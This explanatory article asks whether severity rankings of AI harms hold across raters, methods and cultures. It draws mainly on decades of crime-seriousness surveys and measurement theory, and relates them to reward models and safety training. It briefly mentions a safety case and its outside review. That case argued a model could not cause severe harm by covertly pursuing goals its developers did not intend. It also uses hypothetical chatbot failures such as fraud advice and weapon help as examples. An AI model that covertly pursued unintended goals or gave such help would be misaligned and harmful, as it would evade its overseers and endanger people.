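# Can rankings of AI harm severity be stable across raters and cultures?

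## What is a severity ranking, and where do AI systems use one?

A severity ranking orders harms from least to most severe. Developers of AI models rely on these rankings in safety training, the part of training meant to stop a model from producing harmful output. If a chatbot writes one user an insulting message about a colleague, tells another how to defraud pensioners, and helps a third build a weapon, the developers have to decide whether to penalise these failures equally or some more heavily than others.

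Most people would rank the weapon as most severe and the insult as least severe. They may disagree, however, if the list has fifty harms, the question is asked differently, or the raters come from different countries. If they do, a model trained on one group's ranking learns an order that other groups would reject.

### How a ranking gets into training

A chatbot first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing. Later it goes through reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. People cannot score millions of answers by hand, so developers collect a smaller set of judgments, often choices between two answers to the same request. They then train a separate model, called the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model gives any new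 answer a number, which is used in place of a rater's judgment.

A reward model learns the raters' views on severity. If they score weapon help far below insults, so will the reward model, and the chatbot will give up more helpfulness to avoid weapon help than to avoid insults. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's training for GPT-5 applies stronger penalties to clear or severe violations. The public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF sorts harmful answers by severity level. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tests a reward model on pairs of answers that differ in how badly they break a guideline, and scores it by how often it picks the safer one.

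Some training setups grade responses without considering the type of harm. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), an AI grader scores each response from 1 (a refusal, or nothing harmful) to 5 (complete fulfilment of the request). A slur, a scam and working malware can all get a 5. Because the rubric measures how fully the model complied, it in effect treats all types of harm as equally severe, and training a chatbot on it discourages writing malware no more than writing a slur.

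Severity judgments also matter outside training. In a published safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause "severe harm" by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by outside reviewers, reports that the safety case did not define severe harm. In other work the company had said that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which harms are severe, which works only if people roughly agree. The reviewers saw no such consensus they could use, so they set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

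### What a severity score can mean

A harm's severity score can carry more or less information, depending on the type of scale. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without changing what they represent. The table applies the three types relevant here to the chatbot's three failures, using invented scores.

| Harm | Ordinal | Interval | Ratio |
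|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting text | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Fraud advice | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| Weapon help | 3 | 70 | 200 |

An ordinal scale gives only the order, so the scores 1, 2, 3 could be replaced by 1, 50, 51. On an interval scale, the sizes of the gaps also matter. The step from fraud advice to weapon help (40 points) is four times the step from insult to fraud advice (10 points). But the zero is arbitrary, as it is for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding 100 to every score would keep the gaps the same but change the ratios, so it makes no sense to call weapon help 3.5 times as severe as an insult. A ratio scale has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful. In the last column, weapon help is 100 times as severe as an insult, and doubling every score would not change that.

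*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes Stevens's principle as using only statistics that do not depend on an arbitrary choice between equally legitimate sets of numbers. Averages of ordinal grades break that rule. Suppose chatbot A fails once with an insult and once with weapon help, while chatbot B gives fraud advice twice. If insults, fraud advice and weapon help are graded 1, 2 and 3, both chatbots average 2. Changing the grades to 1, 2 and 10 keeps the harms in the same order but makes A look much worse, at 5.5 against 2. Changing them to 1, 9 and 10 also keeps the order but makes B look worse, at 9 against 5.5.

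AI benchmarks have the same problem. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for dangerous scientific requests, scores a response as S = H × R × (E + N)/8. H is the hazard level of the request, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it does not. E and N, each from 1 to 4, grade how usable the answer is and how much new risk it adds. A level-4 hazard therefore counts twice as much as a level-2 hazard, as if the levels formed a ratio scale. An answer to a level-2 request with the highest E and N scores 2, while an answer to a level-5 request with the lowest E and N scores 1.25. If the five levels were numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, the two answers would score 2 and 4, reversing their order.

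Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, base their measure of AI harms on order alone. They argue that annotators may reliably agree that financial loss is worse than minor inconvenience and less bad than bodily harm, but still disagree about how far apart these harms are in severity. Statisticians have never fully accepted Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using it to guide the design of statistical software, and Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results. Even so, the result of comparing chatbots A and B depends entirely on the labels.

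### What "stable" can mean

Two groups can agree about severity in one respect and disagree in another. In *Types of Consensus in Public Evaluations of Crime* (1984), the sociologist Miethe complained that researchers kept reporting consensus about the seriousness of crimes (their word for severity) without saying how much agreement they meant, or what type. He reexamined interviews in which 200 Baltimore residents had each rated 80 of 140 crimes on a nine-point scale.

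Relative agreement means that people put harms in the same order, and absolute agreement means that they also give the same scores. If women rated every crime exactly one point higher than men did, the two groups would agree perfectly on the order but not on the scores. Black and white respondents in Baltimore came close to this pattern. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.897, but black respondents rated the crimes as more serious overall.

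Agreement can also be global, across the whole list, or local, within one type of harm or one part of the scale. Global agreement is easier to get. Almost any raters will produce a high correlation on a list that runs from loitering to murder, because the items at the extremes contribute most to the figure. Raters can agree on those items while disagreeing about much of the rest. In an earlier survey of adult and juvenile offenders in institutions, Miethe found that the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.962 over all the offences, and at 0.59 once he removed the assaults.

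Group averages agree more closely than individuals do because averaging cancels individual quirks. In Baltimore, the correlation between the two racial groups' average ratings was 0.897. The correlation between one person's ratings and the overall average was 0.567, and between one person and another it was 0.311. A developer who averages twenty judgments of every output should see agreement near the top of that range, while one who sends each pair of outputs to a single rater should see agreement near the bottom.

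A severity ranking may depend on how raters are asked to judge harms. They may pick a point on a fixed scale, name any number they like, or choose the worse of two harms. The ranking may also vary by country and decade. Because a ranking can be stable across methods but not across countries or decades, or the reverse, the claim that "people agree on severity" is too vague to be true or false.

### From correlations to reversed pairs

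Most of the evidence on severity rankings consists of correlations, which are hard to picture. A more concrete measure is the share of reversed pairs, which are pairs of harms that two raters or groups rank in opposite orders.

*Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) describes the three usual correlation coefficients, which all run from -1 to 1. Pearson's r compares the scores themselves. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are rank correlations, which measure how similar two orderings are. Rho compares each item's position in the two lists, while tau compares only the order of the items within each pair. Five harms make ten pairs, so if two groups order nine pairs the same way and reverse one, tau is (9 - 1)/10, or 0.8. Rho for the same two lists is 0.9, so the coefficients are not interchangeable. The share of reversed pairs can be calculated directly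 from tau as (1 - tau)/2, which is 10% here.

Researchers on crime often report Pearson's r. For ratings that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, Xu and colleagues give the link: the expected tau equals (2/π) × arcsin(r). Putting this into the previous formula gives

reversed share = 1/2 - arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. A list of 20 harms contains 190 pairs, and the formula works out as follows.

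| Correlation r | Share of pairs reversed | Reversed pairs out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% | 27 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 48 |
| 0.31 | 40% | 76 |
| 0 | 50% | 95 |

Correlated rankings disagree about the order of more pairs than most readers would guess. Miethe notes that some crime researchers have accepted a correlation above 0.70 as a sign of consensus, but at 0.70 one pair in four is still reversed. For two randomly chosen people in Baltimore, the correlation was 0.311, which means they would disagree about the order of roughly 40% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

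The figures are approximations. The formula still holds under any stretching of the scale that preserves order, as *On eigenvalues of a high-dimensional Kendall's rank correlation matrix with dependence* (2021) points out, but only if r is the correlation between the underlying normal variables rather than the stretched scores. Real ratings also bunch at the ends of the scale and contain ties. When a few extreme crimes raise the correlation, as the assaults did among the offenders, the true share of reversed pairs can be higher than the formula gives.

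The pairs that reverse are mostly harms close in severity. Under the same normal assumption and at r = 0.9, if one group places two harms a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) apart, the chance that the other group orders them the opposite way is about 44%. That chance falls to 7% for harms one standard deviation apart and to about 0.2% for harms two apart. The 14% of pairs that reverse therefore hardly ever include two harms as different in severity as an insult and a weapon.

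Developers already count pairs this way when they test reward models. Their main measure is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that the model orders correctly, which is one minus the share it reverses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticises this measure for treating all errors as equally damaging to training, when some are harmless or even useful. A version that weights errors by the damage they do usually predicted a trained model's performance better, though the correlation could still be weak. Counting reversed pairs between two countries has the same problem, because swapping two minor harms counts as much as swapping a minor harm and a serious one.

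### Why crime surveys, and where they mislead

Criminology has the longest record of research on severity judgments. Researchers have surveyed the public on the severity of crimes since the 1960s, and *Measuring Crime Seriousness Perceptions* (Stylianou, 2003) reviews this literature, which is largely about how far people agree. Research on AI harms has a shorter record. In the crime surveys, many raters in many countries have done nearly the same task, which is to read a short description of a crime and judge how bad it is. A rater who grades chatbot outputs for a safety team does a similar task.

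But a crime described in a survey has already happened, whereas it is usually uncertain whether an AI output will contribute to harm. Fraud advice hurts nobody until someone acts on it, and the same advice may be easy to find online. Vei and colleagues therefore separate harms, which have occurred, from risks, which may never occur. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, depends on whether a response would "materially lower the barrier" to harmful action. A rater applying such a rule has to judge how bad the outcome would be, how likely it is, and how much the output adds. Two raters who agree on how bad fraud is can still disagree about how likely it is or how much the output adds.

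Crime descriptions also tend to include facts that chatbot logs lack. In an earlier analysis of the Baltimore data, Miethe found that three features of the descriptions accounted for over 71% of the variation in average ratings: the type of harm, whether the act was intentional, and whether the victim consented. Someone who asks a chatbot what current will ignite a pyrotechnic charge may be planning a fireworks display or an attack, and the rater often cannot tell which.

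People know roughly which crimes bring long sentences, and Miethe raises the possibility that they agree on severity because they share this knowledge, rather than because they judge the conduct itself alike. If so, we should expect raters of AI harms to agree less than raters of crimes, because no law ranks chatbot outputs by severity. The comparison between crimes and AI outputs is closest for insults and threats, where the text itself causes the harm and raters don't have to guess what a user will do with it.

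## How do researchers measure how serious a harm is?

There are three usual ways to ask someone how severe a street robbery is. In magnitude estimation, an interviewer says that stealing a parked bicycle counts as 10 and asks for any number that puts the robbery in proportion to it, so a robbery four times as severe gets 40. In category rating, the interviewer asks where the robbery belongs on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 9. In paired comparison, the interviewer asks whether the robbery or the bicycle theft is worse. Grading chatbot answers from 1 to 5 is category rating, and choosing between two answers is paired comparison.

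Respondents find some of these tasks harder than others. *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons* (Trynes, 1993) describes a 1978 study in which Walker gave the same people all three tasks. They could easily say which of two offences was worse, but had more trouble putting numbers on them. However, a magnitude estimate is supposed to show how many times worse one crime is than another, while a choice between two crimes gives only their order.

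### Magnitude estimation

Stevens, who classified the types of measurement scale, developed magnitude estimation in the 1950s to study sensations such as loudness. The researcher usually picks a reference item, called the modulus, and fixes its score. Respondents may then use any numbers, including fractions, and the scale has no upper limit.

This freedom makes averaging awkward because some people use much bigger numbers than others. Researchers therefore use the geometric mean, which they find by multiplying the n answers and taking the nth root. Suppose three raters score two crimes as follows (the numbers are invented).

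| | Shoplifting | Robbery |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 20 |
| Rater B | 20 | 50 |
| Rater C | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary mean | 11.7 | 356.7 |
| Geometric mean | 10 | 100 |

Robbery is 10 times as severe as shoplifting by the geometric mean, but about 31 times as severe by the ordinary mean, almost entirely because of rater C. If C had multiplied both answers by ten, giving 100 and 10,000, the ratio of the ordinary means would have risen to about 81. The ratio of the geometric means would still be 10, because both geometric means would have risen by the same factor. Dividing each crime's geometric mean by that of one baseline crime gives a ratio score. With shoplifting as the baseline, shoplifting scores 1 and robbery scores 10.

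Stevens also proposed a law for such judgments. If X is a physical quantity and J is how large people judge it to be, then J = k × X^b, where k and b are constants. Multiplying X by ten always multiplies J by the same factor. Most crimes have no physical quantity to put in the formula, but thefts have a dollar value. In early 1977 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the US Census Bureau tested the law while preparing a national survey. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, a US government agency that published the results in 1985, gives the fitted formula in logarithms. Rewritten as a power law, it is

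severity = 23.5 × (dollars stolen)^0.244

The formula predicts a severity of 41.2 for a $10 theft and 222.2 for a $10,000 theft, and the geometric means of respondents' ratings were 41.4 and 220.8. Respondents therefore rated the theft of a thousand times as much money a little over five times as severe. Under the formula, a theft has to involve about 17 times as much money to be twice as severe.

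Psychologists at Stony Brook used a different check for crimes that have no dollar value. They had 40 undergraduates judge the severity of 30 crimes, sometimes by giving a number and sometimes by drawing a line. If both methods preserve the same ratios, a crime given twice the number should also get a line twice as long, and the exponent relating the two should be 1. The exponent was 0.98 after a correction for a known bias in line drawing. Three further experiments gave 1.03, 1.03 and 1.18. The students gave consistent ratios, but this cannot show that they experience severity as a quantity with ratios.

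### Sellin and Wolfgang's two scales

Sellin and Wolfgang's *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964) introduced magnitude estimation to criminology. They objected that the FBI's crime index counted every reported offence as one, so 100 extra thefts raised it as much as 100 extra murders. They wanted to weight each offence by its severity, so they first needed a way to measure severity.

The researchers started from the Philadelphia police crime code and wrote 141 one-sentence descriptions of offences, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. A pilot group of 17 people sorted the offences into seven levels. Juvenile court judges, police officers and university students then rated them. Finally, students at the University of Pennsylvania rated a shorter list of 21 offences on an 11-category scale and an open-ended numerical scale.

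On a graph of category scores against open-ended scores, the points follow a curve that flattens at the top, because the category scores level off while the open-ended scores keep climbing. Someone who gives a serious assault a 10 on an 11-point scale has no room left to rate a murder higher. Trynes reports that residents in the Baltimore survey found the nine-point scale easy to use but often gave the gravest crimes a 9. When two crimes both have a 9, the scale cannot show which is worse or by how much.

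### The national survey of 1977

Sellin and Wolfgang's raters were mostly professionals and students. To find out what the public thought, the Census Bureau added questions on severity to its regular crime survey from July to December 1977. Interviewers questioned 51,623 of the 59,431 adults selected. (The published summary gives 60,000.) *National Survey of Crime Severity* (Wolfgang, Figlio and colleagues, 1985) reports ratings of 204 offences. Nobody rated all of them, because they were spread across 12 versions of the form. Each version had 25 items: the stolen bicycle, with its score of 10 already filled in, three practice items and 21 others.

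Interviewers told respondents that a crime 20 times as serious as the bicycle theft should get around 200, one half as serious should get around 5, and something that should not be a crime should get 0. A single 0 makes a geometric mean 0, so the researchers changed every 0 to 1. A respondent who thought an act should be legal therefore counted as judging it one-tenth as serious as stealing a bicycle.

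The published figures are ratio scores that use the theft of one dollar as the baseline, rather than the theft of the bicycle. The Bureau of Justice Statistics first published them in 1984 in *The Severity of Crime*. These six scores span the range.

| Offence | Score |
|---|---|
| Planting a bomb in a public building, killing 20 people | 72.1 |
| Stabbing a victim to death | 35.7 |
| A legislator taking a $10,000 bribe for a vote | 16.9 |
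| Breaking into a home and stealing $1,000 | 9.6 |
| Picking a pocket of $10 | 3.3 |
| Playing truant from school, under the age of 16 | 0.2 |

If the scores are read as ratios, the burglary is about three times as severe as the pickpocketing. But a bomb that kills 20 people is only 1.6 times as severe as one that kills a single person (which scored 43.9), so adding up the scores of separate harms can mislead.

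The scores broadly follow the order most people would expect, but some neighbouring ones don't. Beating someone with fists scored 7.3 if the victim needed no medical treatment, 6.2 if the victim saw a doctor and 6.9 if the victim went to hospital. Arson that caused $100,000 of damage scored 24.9, and arson that caused $500,000 of damage scored 22.3. Hardly anyone who saw both versions would call the smaller fire worse. The Bureau of Justice Statistics suggests that this may be because different people rated different items. In the example above, geometric means cancelled out rater C's large numbers because C had rated both crimes. When different people rate the two crimes, their tendencies to use large or small numbers cancel only on average.

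### Can the survey compare groups?

The survey also reported differences between groups. For instance, victims of crime gave higher scores than other people, and older people scored large thefts higher than younger people did. Parton, Hansel and Stratton (1991) argue in *Measuring Crime Seriousness* that the survey's variant of magnitude estimation makes most of these differences impossible to interpret.

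A fixed reference item is enough to make two groups appear to disagree about crimes they judge the same way. For example, the reference item might be bicycle theft, which both groups must score as 10. If group B considers bicycle theft twice as bad as group A does, but the groups agree about every other crime, group B will give every other crime half of group A's score. Group B will then look more lenient about murder, fraud and everything else, although its only real difference is that it is stricter about bicycle theft. Switching to another baseline, such as the theft of a dollar, only moves the problem to that item.

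Whether a scale uses a reference crime may affect how groups' scores compare. In the national survey, Black respondents generally gave lower scores than white respondents. In Baltimore, where the scale had no reference crime, Miethe found the opposite. The two surveys also differed in their samples and lists of crimes, so the reference crime may not explain the difference.

The survey's designers knew that reference items were contentious. Stevens had suggested varying the reference or dropping it, and the Stony Brook psychologists had stopped supplying one in their experiments. The designers kept the bicycle as a reference because most respondents in field tests were more comfortable with it. Without a reference, each respondent would have chosen their own unit, and differences between two groups' overall scores would have been no easier to interpret.

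Parton and colleagues' second objection is more fundamental. On one reading of the results, as many as a quarter of respondents did not make magnitude estimates at all. They may have given bigger numbers to worse crimes without keeping the numbers in proportion. Interviewers following the script would not have caught this, because after the practice items they confirmed only whether the respondent found the robbery more serious than the bicycle theft, less serious or equally serious, but not by how much. They recorded only 1,384 people, or 2.3% of those selected, as unable to understand the task.

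The earlier 1985 report answers part of this. The close fit between thefts and the power law suggests that respondents as a group kept some kind of proportion. Researchers who use magnitude estimation often train people first by having them match numbers to the lengths of lines. The survey's designers had tried this and found that practice on crimes, but not on lines, helped respondents understand the task. But a good fit for the average does not show that each person was making ratio judgments, and it covers only thefts. Parton and colleagues also consider the line-drawing experiments irrelevant to judging the survey's method. The students in those experiments had practised in a laboratory, whereas the survey's respondents were members of the public who had three practice items and an interviewer.

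Neither objection changes the order of the crimes much. In the bicycle example, halving all of group B's scores does not change its order. Someone who gives bigger numbers to worse crimes, without regard to proportion, still puts them in the right order.

### Does the order survive a change of method?

The cleanest test comes from the survey's own trial run in February 1977. The researchers gave about 2,450 people one of two versions at random. One version used open-ended numbers, and the other used a scale from 1 to 1,000. Both included the same 12 core offences, which make 66 pairs. By a count from the published averages, the two versions put three pairs in opposite orders:

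- an injury that needs hospital treatment and a $10,000 theft
- an injury that a doctor treats and a $10 robbery with a weapon
- a $50 theft and a $10 burglary

All three were close calls. On the open-ended scale, the two scores in each pair were within 15% of each other.

In another trial, two criminology classes at the University of Pennsylvania scored the same 20 offences. One class read the questions on paper and could look back at earlier answers. The other heard the questions read out and had to write each answer on a separate card without looking back. The two classes ranked seven of the 190 pairs of offences in a different order.

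Both trials compared one way of giving numbers with another, but in paired comparison respondents give no numbers and only choose which of two harms is more serious. The psychologist Thurstone first applied this method to crimes in 1927, when he had 266 students compare 19 offences two at a time. He built a scale by converting the share of people who chose one crime over another into a distance on the bell curve. A 50–50 split means a distance of 0. If 84% of people choose the same crime, the distance is about 1 standard deviation, and if 98% do, it is about 2.05. If everyone does, the formula gives an infinite distance, so researchers discard very lopsided pairs and build the scale from the rest.

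Trynes used this method in New Zealand, asking 40 university students and 37 soldiers to compare ten crimes, described only by name, in all 45 possible pairs. A year earlier, Davis had used magnitude estimation with 115 members of the public in Christchurch. Eight crimes appeared in both studies, and their order was the same except that Trynes's respondents ranked theft above receiving stolen property and Davis's ranked it below. With only one of the 28 pairs reversed, Spearman's rho is 0.976, although the thesis gives 0.989.

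| What changed | Harms | Pairs reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended numbers or a scale of 1 to 1,000 | 12 | 3 of 66 | 5% |
| Questions on paper or read aloud | 20 | 7 of 190 | 4% |
| Paired comparison or magnitude estimation | 8 | 1 of 28 | 4% |

All three shares are well below the 14% expected at a correlation of 0.9. The New Zealand result is notable because both the respondents and the method differed, and either difference could have changed the order. But it is easy to agree on the order of eight crimes that range from murder to cannabis use, and all three comparisons use group averages. In Walker's study, the same people used all three methods, and Trynes reports considerable consistency in their ratings from one method to the next.

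The order of the questions could also affect the severity ranking, because a crime may look worse after a trivial one. Kvålseth dealt with this in 1980 by giving 25 Norwegian students 25 offences in a balanced design, with each offence spread evenly across positions in the list. The Bureau of Justice Statistics reports that their scores still correlated at 0.96 with those of Harvard students in an earlier study.

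The national survey contains one hint of an effect. The first crime every respondent scored, straight after the bicycle theft, was a robbery in which the victim is injured but not hospitalised. It scored 4.4, less than the 5.1 for a $10 robbery by force in which nobody is hurt. Respondents may have kept their first answer close to the bicycle theft's score of 10. The sparse wording, which mentions neither force nor money, could also explain the low score. There is no sign of a shift by the third practice item, the fatal stabbing, which scored 35.7, while a near-identical killing elsewhere on the forms scored 35.6.

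Miethe suggested in 1982 that instructions referring to the law also bias people's ratings. Later research found that such references were not a major factor, so the way researchers introduce the task probably does not explain the agreement in crime surveys. The agreement could still come from what respondents already know about sentencing.

The details in a crime's description matter more than any of this. In a second experiment, Trynes gave 51 students a mild and a severe version of each of the ten crimes. In the mild theft, for example, someone cashed a stolen cheque for $50, and in the severe one, someone used stolen cheques and credit cards to get $1,500 in cash and goods. The crimes moved up or down the scale systematically with the amount of harm. A ranking of bare categories such as "theft" and "assault" is therefore a poor guide to where a particular theft or assault belongs.

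### Distances depend on the method

The distances between crimes' severity scores changed far more than their order did. In the 1977 trial, people rated a fatal injury 3.2 times as severe as one that needed hospital treatment when they used open-ended numbers, and 2.2 times as severe when they used the scale from 1 to 1,000. Even a 1,000-point scale compressed the differences between the most severe crimes. The two Pennsylvania classes differed by more. Both scored a rape with no other injury above an assault that put the victim in hospital. The class that read the questions scored the two almost equally, at 68.6 for the rape and 68.3 for the assault, while the class that heard them scored the rape more than twice as high as the assault, at 91.4 against 43.3.

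The rating method can determine whether groups appear to agree on how far apart offences are in severity. In 1975 Figlio asked 933 prison inmates, juvenile detainees and university students to rate 20 offences. Some used an 11-point scale and others chose their own numbers. On the 11-point scale, the three groups ranked and spaced the offences similarly. With open-ended numbers they still agreed on the order, but the students spread the offences much further apart than the adult inmates did. The ratings alone cannot show whether the fixed scale hid a real difference in how far apart the groups placed the offences, or the open-ended scale picked up a difference in how freely they used large numbers.

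Distances on a paired-comparison scale measure how consistently people choose one crime over another as the worse. If 97% of respondents say that murder is worse than burglary, and 97% say that it is worse than shoplifting, murder is the same distance from both, even if everyone thinks burglary is ten times as bad as shoplifting. Stevens found that scales based on how inconsistently people choose are roughly proportional to the logarithm of magnitude scores. If so, each step up a paired-comparison scale multiplies severity by a fixed factor, whereas a step up an ordinary rating scale is usually taken to add a fixed amount.

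Any of the three methods will therefore rank murder above burglary and burglary above truancy. None of them reliably orders two beatings that differ only in whether the victim saw a doctor, unless the same people judge both. A claim about how many times as severe one harm is as another holds only for the method that produced it. In the open-ended version of the 1977 trial, a death scored 31 times as high as the theft of a dollar, but on the scale from 1 to 1,000 it scored only about 22 times as high.

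## How closely do people in one country agree on the order of crimes?

Most of the evidence that a ranking holds when the method changes is about averages. Researchers pooled the answers of dozens or thousands of people before comparing rankings, which hides how much individuals agree with each other. The most detailed figures on individuals come from the Baltimore survey that Miethe later reanalysed. The sociologists Rossi, Waite, Bose and Berk ran that survey, published it in 1974 and reported broad agreement about which crimes were worse.

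Rossi's team turned the FBI's general crime categories into specific acts, such as murder, shoplifting and loitering. They split the 140 acts into two lists of 80, with 20 acts on both, and 100 people rated each list on a nine-point scale. The sample had 125 white and 75 Black residents. The researchers filled quotas instead of drawing names at random, so the results may not hold for the whole city.

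The survey is old and small, but *A Comparison of Public and Police Perceptions of the Seriousness of Crime* (2025) notes that researchers have hardly measured the public's views in recent years.

### From groups to individuals

Miethe found less agreement as he moved from group averages to individuals. The last column of the table converts each of his three correlations into a share of reversed pairs, using the formula for normally distributed ratings.

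| Comparison | Correlation | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| White average and Black average | 0.897 | 15% |
| One person and the overall average | 0.567 | 31% |
| One person and another | 0.311 | 40% |

A list of 80 crimes contains 3,160 pairs. Two residents rating the same list would put about 1,260 of those pairs in opposite orders, compared with 1,580 if their ratings were unrelated. Both estimates are rough, partly because a nine-point scale forces ties. Even someone who spread the 80 crimes as evenly as possible over the nine points would give both crimes the same score in 316 pairs.

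Residents also varied widely around the middle figure. The correlation between one person's ratings and the overall average ranged from -0.05 to 0.87, so at least one resident's ratings were almost unrelated to the average. Miethe left out people who gave every crime the same score, because a correlation can't be calculated without some variation, and 193 of the 200 residents remained.

Few other studies have looked at individuals. *The perceived seriousness of crimes* (Borg, Hermann and Bilsky, 2022) cites a 1991 study by Rossi and colleagues in which the average correlation between one person and the whole sample was 0.54. That is close to Miethe's 0.567 and again means nearly a third of pairs of crimes are reversed.

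### Why averages agree so well

Suppose each rating has a part that all raters share and a personal part. The personal part includes real differences of opinion as well as slips, such as misreading a question. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.311, the shared part makes up about 31% of the variation in one person's ratings and the personal part makes up 69%. Averaging n people leaves the shared part alone. It divides the variance of the personal part by n, because one person's high score tends to offset another's low one. The expected correlation between the averages of two groups, each with n people, is therefore

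correlation = 0.311 / (0.311 + 0.689/n)

Psychologists know this as the Spearman–Brown formula. It gives these results for Baltimore.

| People in each group | Expected correlation | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 7% |

People's opinions are the same in every row. Two groups of 20 people would reach a correlation of 0.9, which researchers usually describe as strong consensus, even though any two members disagree on 40% of pairs of crimes.

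The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the personal parts are unrelated, but it fits Miethe's results well. It predicts a correlation of 0.56 (the square root of 0.311) between one person's judgments and the average of a large group, and Miethe found 0.567.

It also gives a fairer way to judge the 0.897 correlation between white and Black residents' average ratings. Most crimes had ratings from about 62 white and 37 Black residents. If race had made no difference, averages from groups of those sizes should have correlated at about 0.95. The actual correlation was a little lower, so the two groups probably differed in how they ordered some crimes. But that difference is small compared with the disagreement between individuals.

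A developer who wants to know the public's average ranking of harms may therefore need only a few dozen raters. But adding more raters won't bring that average closer to each person's own ranking. With Baltimore's figures, even a perfectly measured average would put about 31% of pairs in the opposite order from a typical person's ranking.

### Why extreme crimes dominate

Extreme crimes can produce a high correlation because calculating Pearson's r involves multiplying each crime's distance from the mean score in one group by its distance from the mean in the other. Crimes far from both means produce large products, as in this invented example, where both groups have a mean of 5.

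| Crime | Group A | Group B | Product of distances from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Shoplifting | 4 | 6 | -1 |
| Tax evasion | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Burglary | 6 | 4 | -1 |
| Murder | 9 | 9 | 16 |

The products add up to 30. Dividing by 34, the largest total possible with these scores, gives a correlation of 0.88. But the groups rank the three middle crimes in opposite orders, so without loitering and murder the correlation would be -1. Three of the ten pairs are reversed, about twice the share the formula gives for a correlation of 0.88.

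Figlio's adult and juvenile offenders showed a similar but less extreme change. When Miethe removed the assaults, the correlation between the two groups fell from 0.962 to 0.59, which means the share of reversed pairs rose from about 9% to 30%.

Removing the gravest crimes leaves crimes that are closer together in severity, and people reverse close pairs more often, so the fall does not mean that the offenders disagreed more about thefts than about assaults. Even so, the 0.962 would have badly misled anyone who needed to rank the remaining offences. A team that grades chatbot outputs is in the same position if most of its cases are moderately harmful and very few involve weapons.

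Miethe also had four people who worked in criminal justice sort the Baltimore crimes into five types, and dropped the 30 crimes that fitted more than one. "Victimless" was the researchers' label for acts such as prostitution and selling drugs, and "public order" covered offences such as loitering and joining a riot.

| Type of crime | Crimes | White and Black averages | One person and the overall average | One person and another |
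|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 30 | 0.936 | 0.535 | 0.279 |
| Property | 26 | 0.667 | 0.419 | 0.254 |
| White-collar | 13 | 0.932 | 0.452 | 0.251 |
| Victimless | 12 | 0.933 | 0.574 | 0.339 |
| Public order | 29 | 0.837 | 0.545 | 0.292 |

The groups agreed least on property offences. Their correlation of 0.667 implies that they put about 27% of the pairs (87 of 325) in opposite order. This may be because Black residents had no common ranking of these offences, rather than because the two groups had different rankings. Individual Black residents' ratings correlated with their own group's average at only 0.215, compared with 0.355 for white residents. Without a common ranking, an average of about 37 people's ratings would still contain a lot of noise, and it would correlate poorly with any other group's average.

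Group averages can agree closely even when individuals do not. For white-collar crimes, the two racial groups' averages correlated at 0.932, but two individuals' ratings correlated at only 0.251, the lowest figure in the table. Individuals agreed more about the violent and victimless crimes, which had the highest average scores, and about public order offences, which had the lowest. A few items could also affect the level of agreement within a category. Removing the sale of heroin and LSD from the victimless crimes lowered the correlation between one person's ratings and the overall average from 0.574 to 0.525.

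### Is the consensus an artefact?

Some survey instructions may create agreement, although later research found little support for Miethe's suspicion in 1982 that references to the law bias people's ratings. Borg and colleagues point to a survey that told respondents to consider how wrongful, harmful and common each crime was before judging its seriousness. They argue that suggesting criteria may produce more consensus because everyone then uses similar ones. A detailed rubric for grading AI outputs could have the same effect. Higher agreement would then show that raters can follow the rubric, but not that they would have ranked the harms the same way without it.

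The choice of crimes is a more serious problem. In *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, the legal scholar Robinson describes two studies of the limits of agreement about serious wrongdoing. The studies did not find those limits, because people agreed so closely when they ranked the scenarios by how much blame the offender deserved. In *Concordance & Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, Robinson and Kurzban say that the shared intuitions cover physical aggression, taking things without consent, and deception in transactions.

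Differences in the scenarios explain much of the apparent contradiction between Robinson's results and Miethe's. In *A Core of Agreement*, Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) quote Robinson's team as saying that it wrote its 24 scenarios, which produced high agreement, using only principles it already knew almost everyone shared intuitively. People might all agree, for example, that stealing more is worse than stealing less. Rossi's list, by contrast, mixed violence with drug use, tax violations and business fraud, and people had to decide how these compared.

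Robinson's critics were therefore right that the result depends on the cases, but Robinson never claimed that people agree about everything. *Disagreements about Justice* (2013) presents two further studies in which agreement broke down as the cases moved away from the core. Both sides' evidence suggests that people agree closely when one case is plainly a worse version of another, and much less when they have to compare different kinds of wrong.

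Hong Kong researchers Kwan, Ip and Kwan (2000), in *Crime Index With Thurstone's Scaling of Crime Severity*, used paired comparisons of 15 types of crime to build an index that counts serious crimes more heavily. A single index is harder to defend if men and women, or young and old people, would weight the crimes differently.

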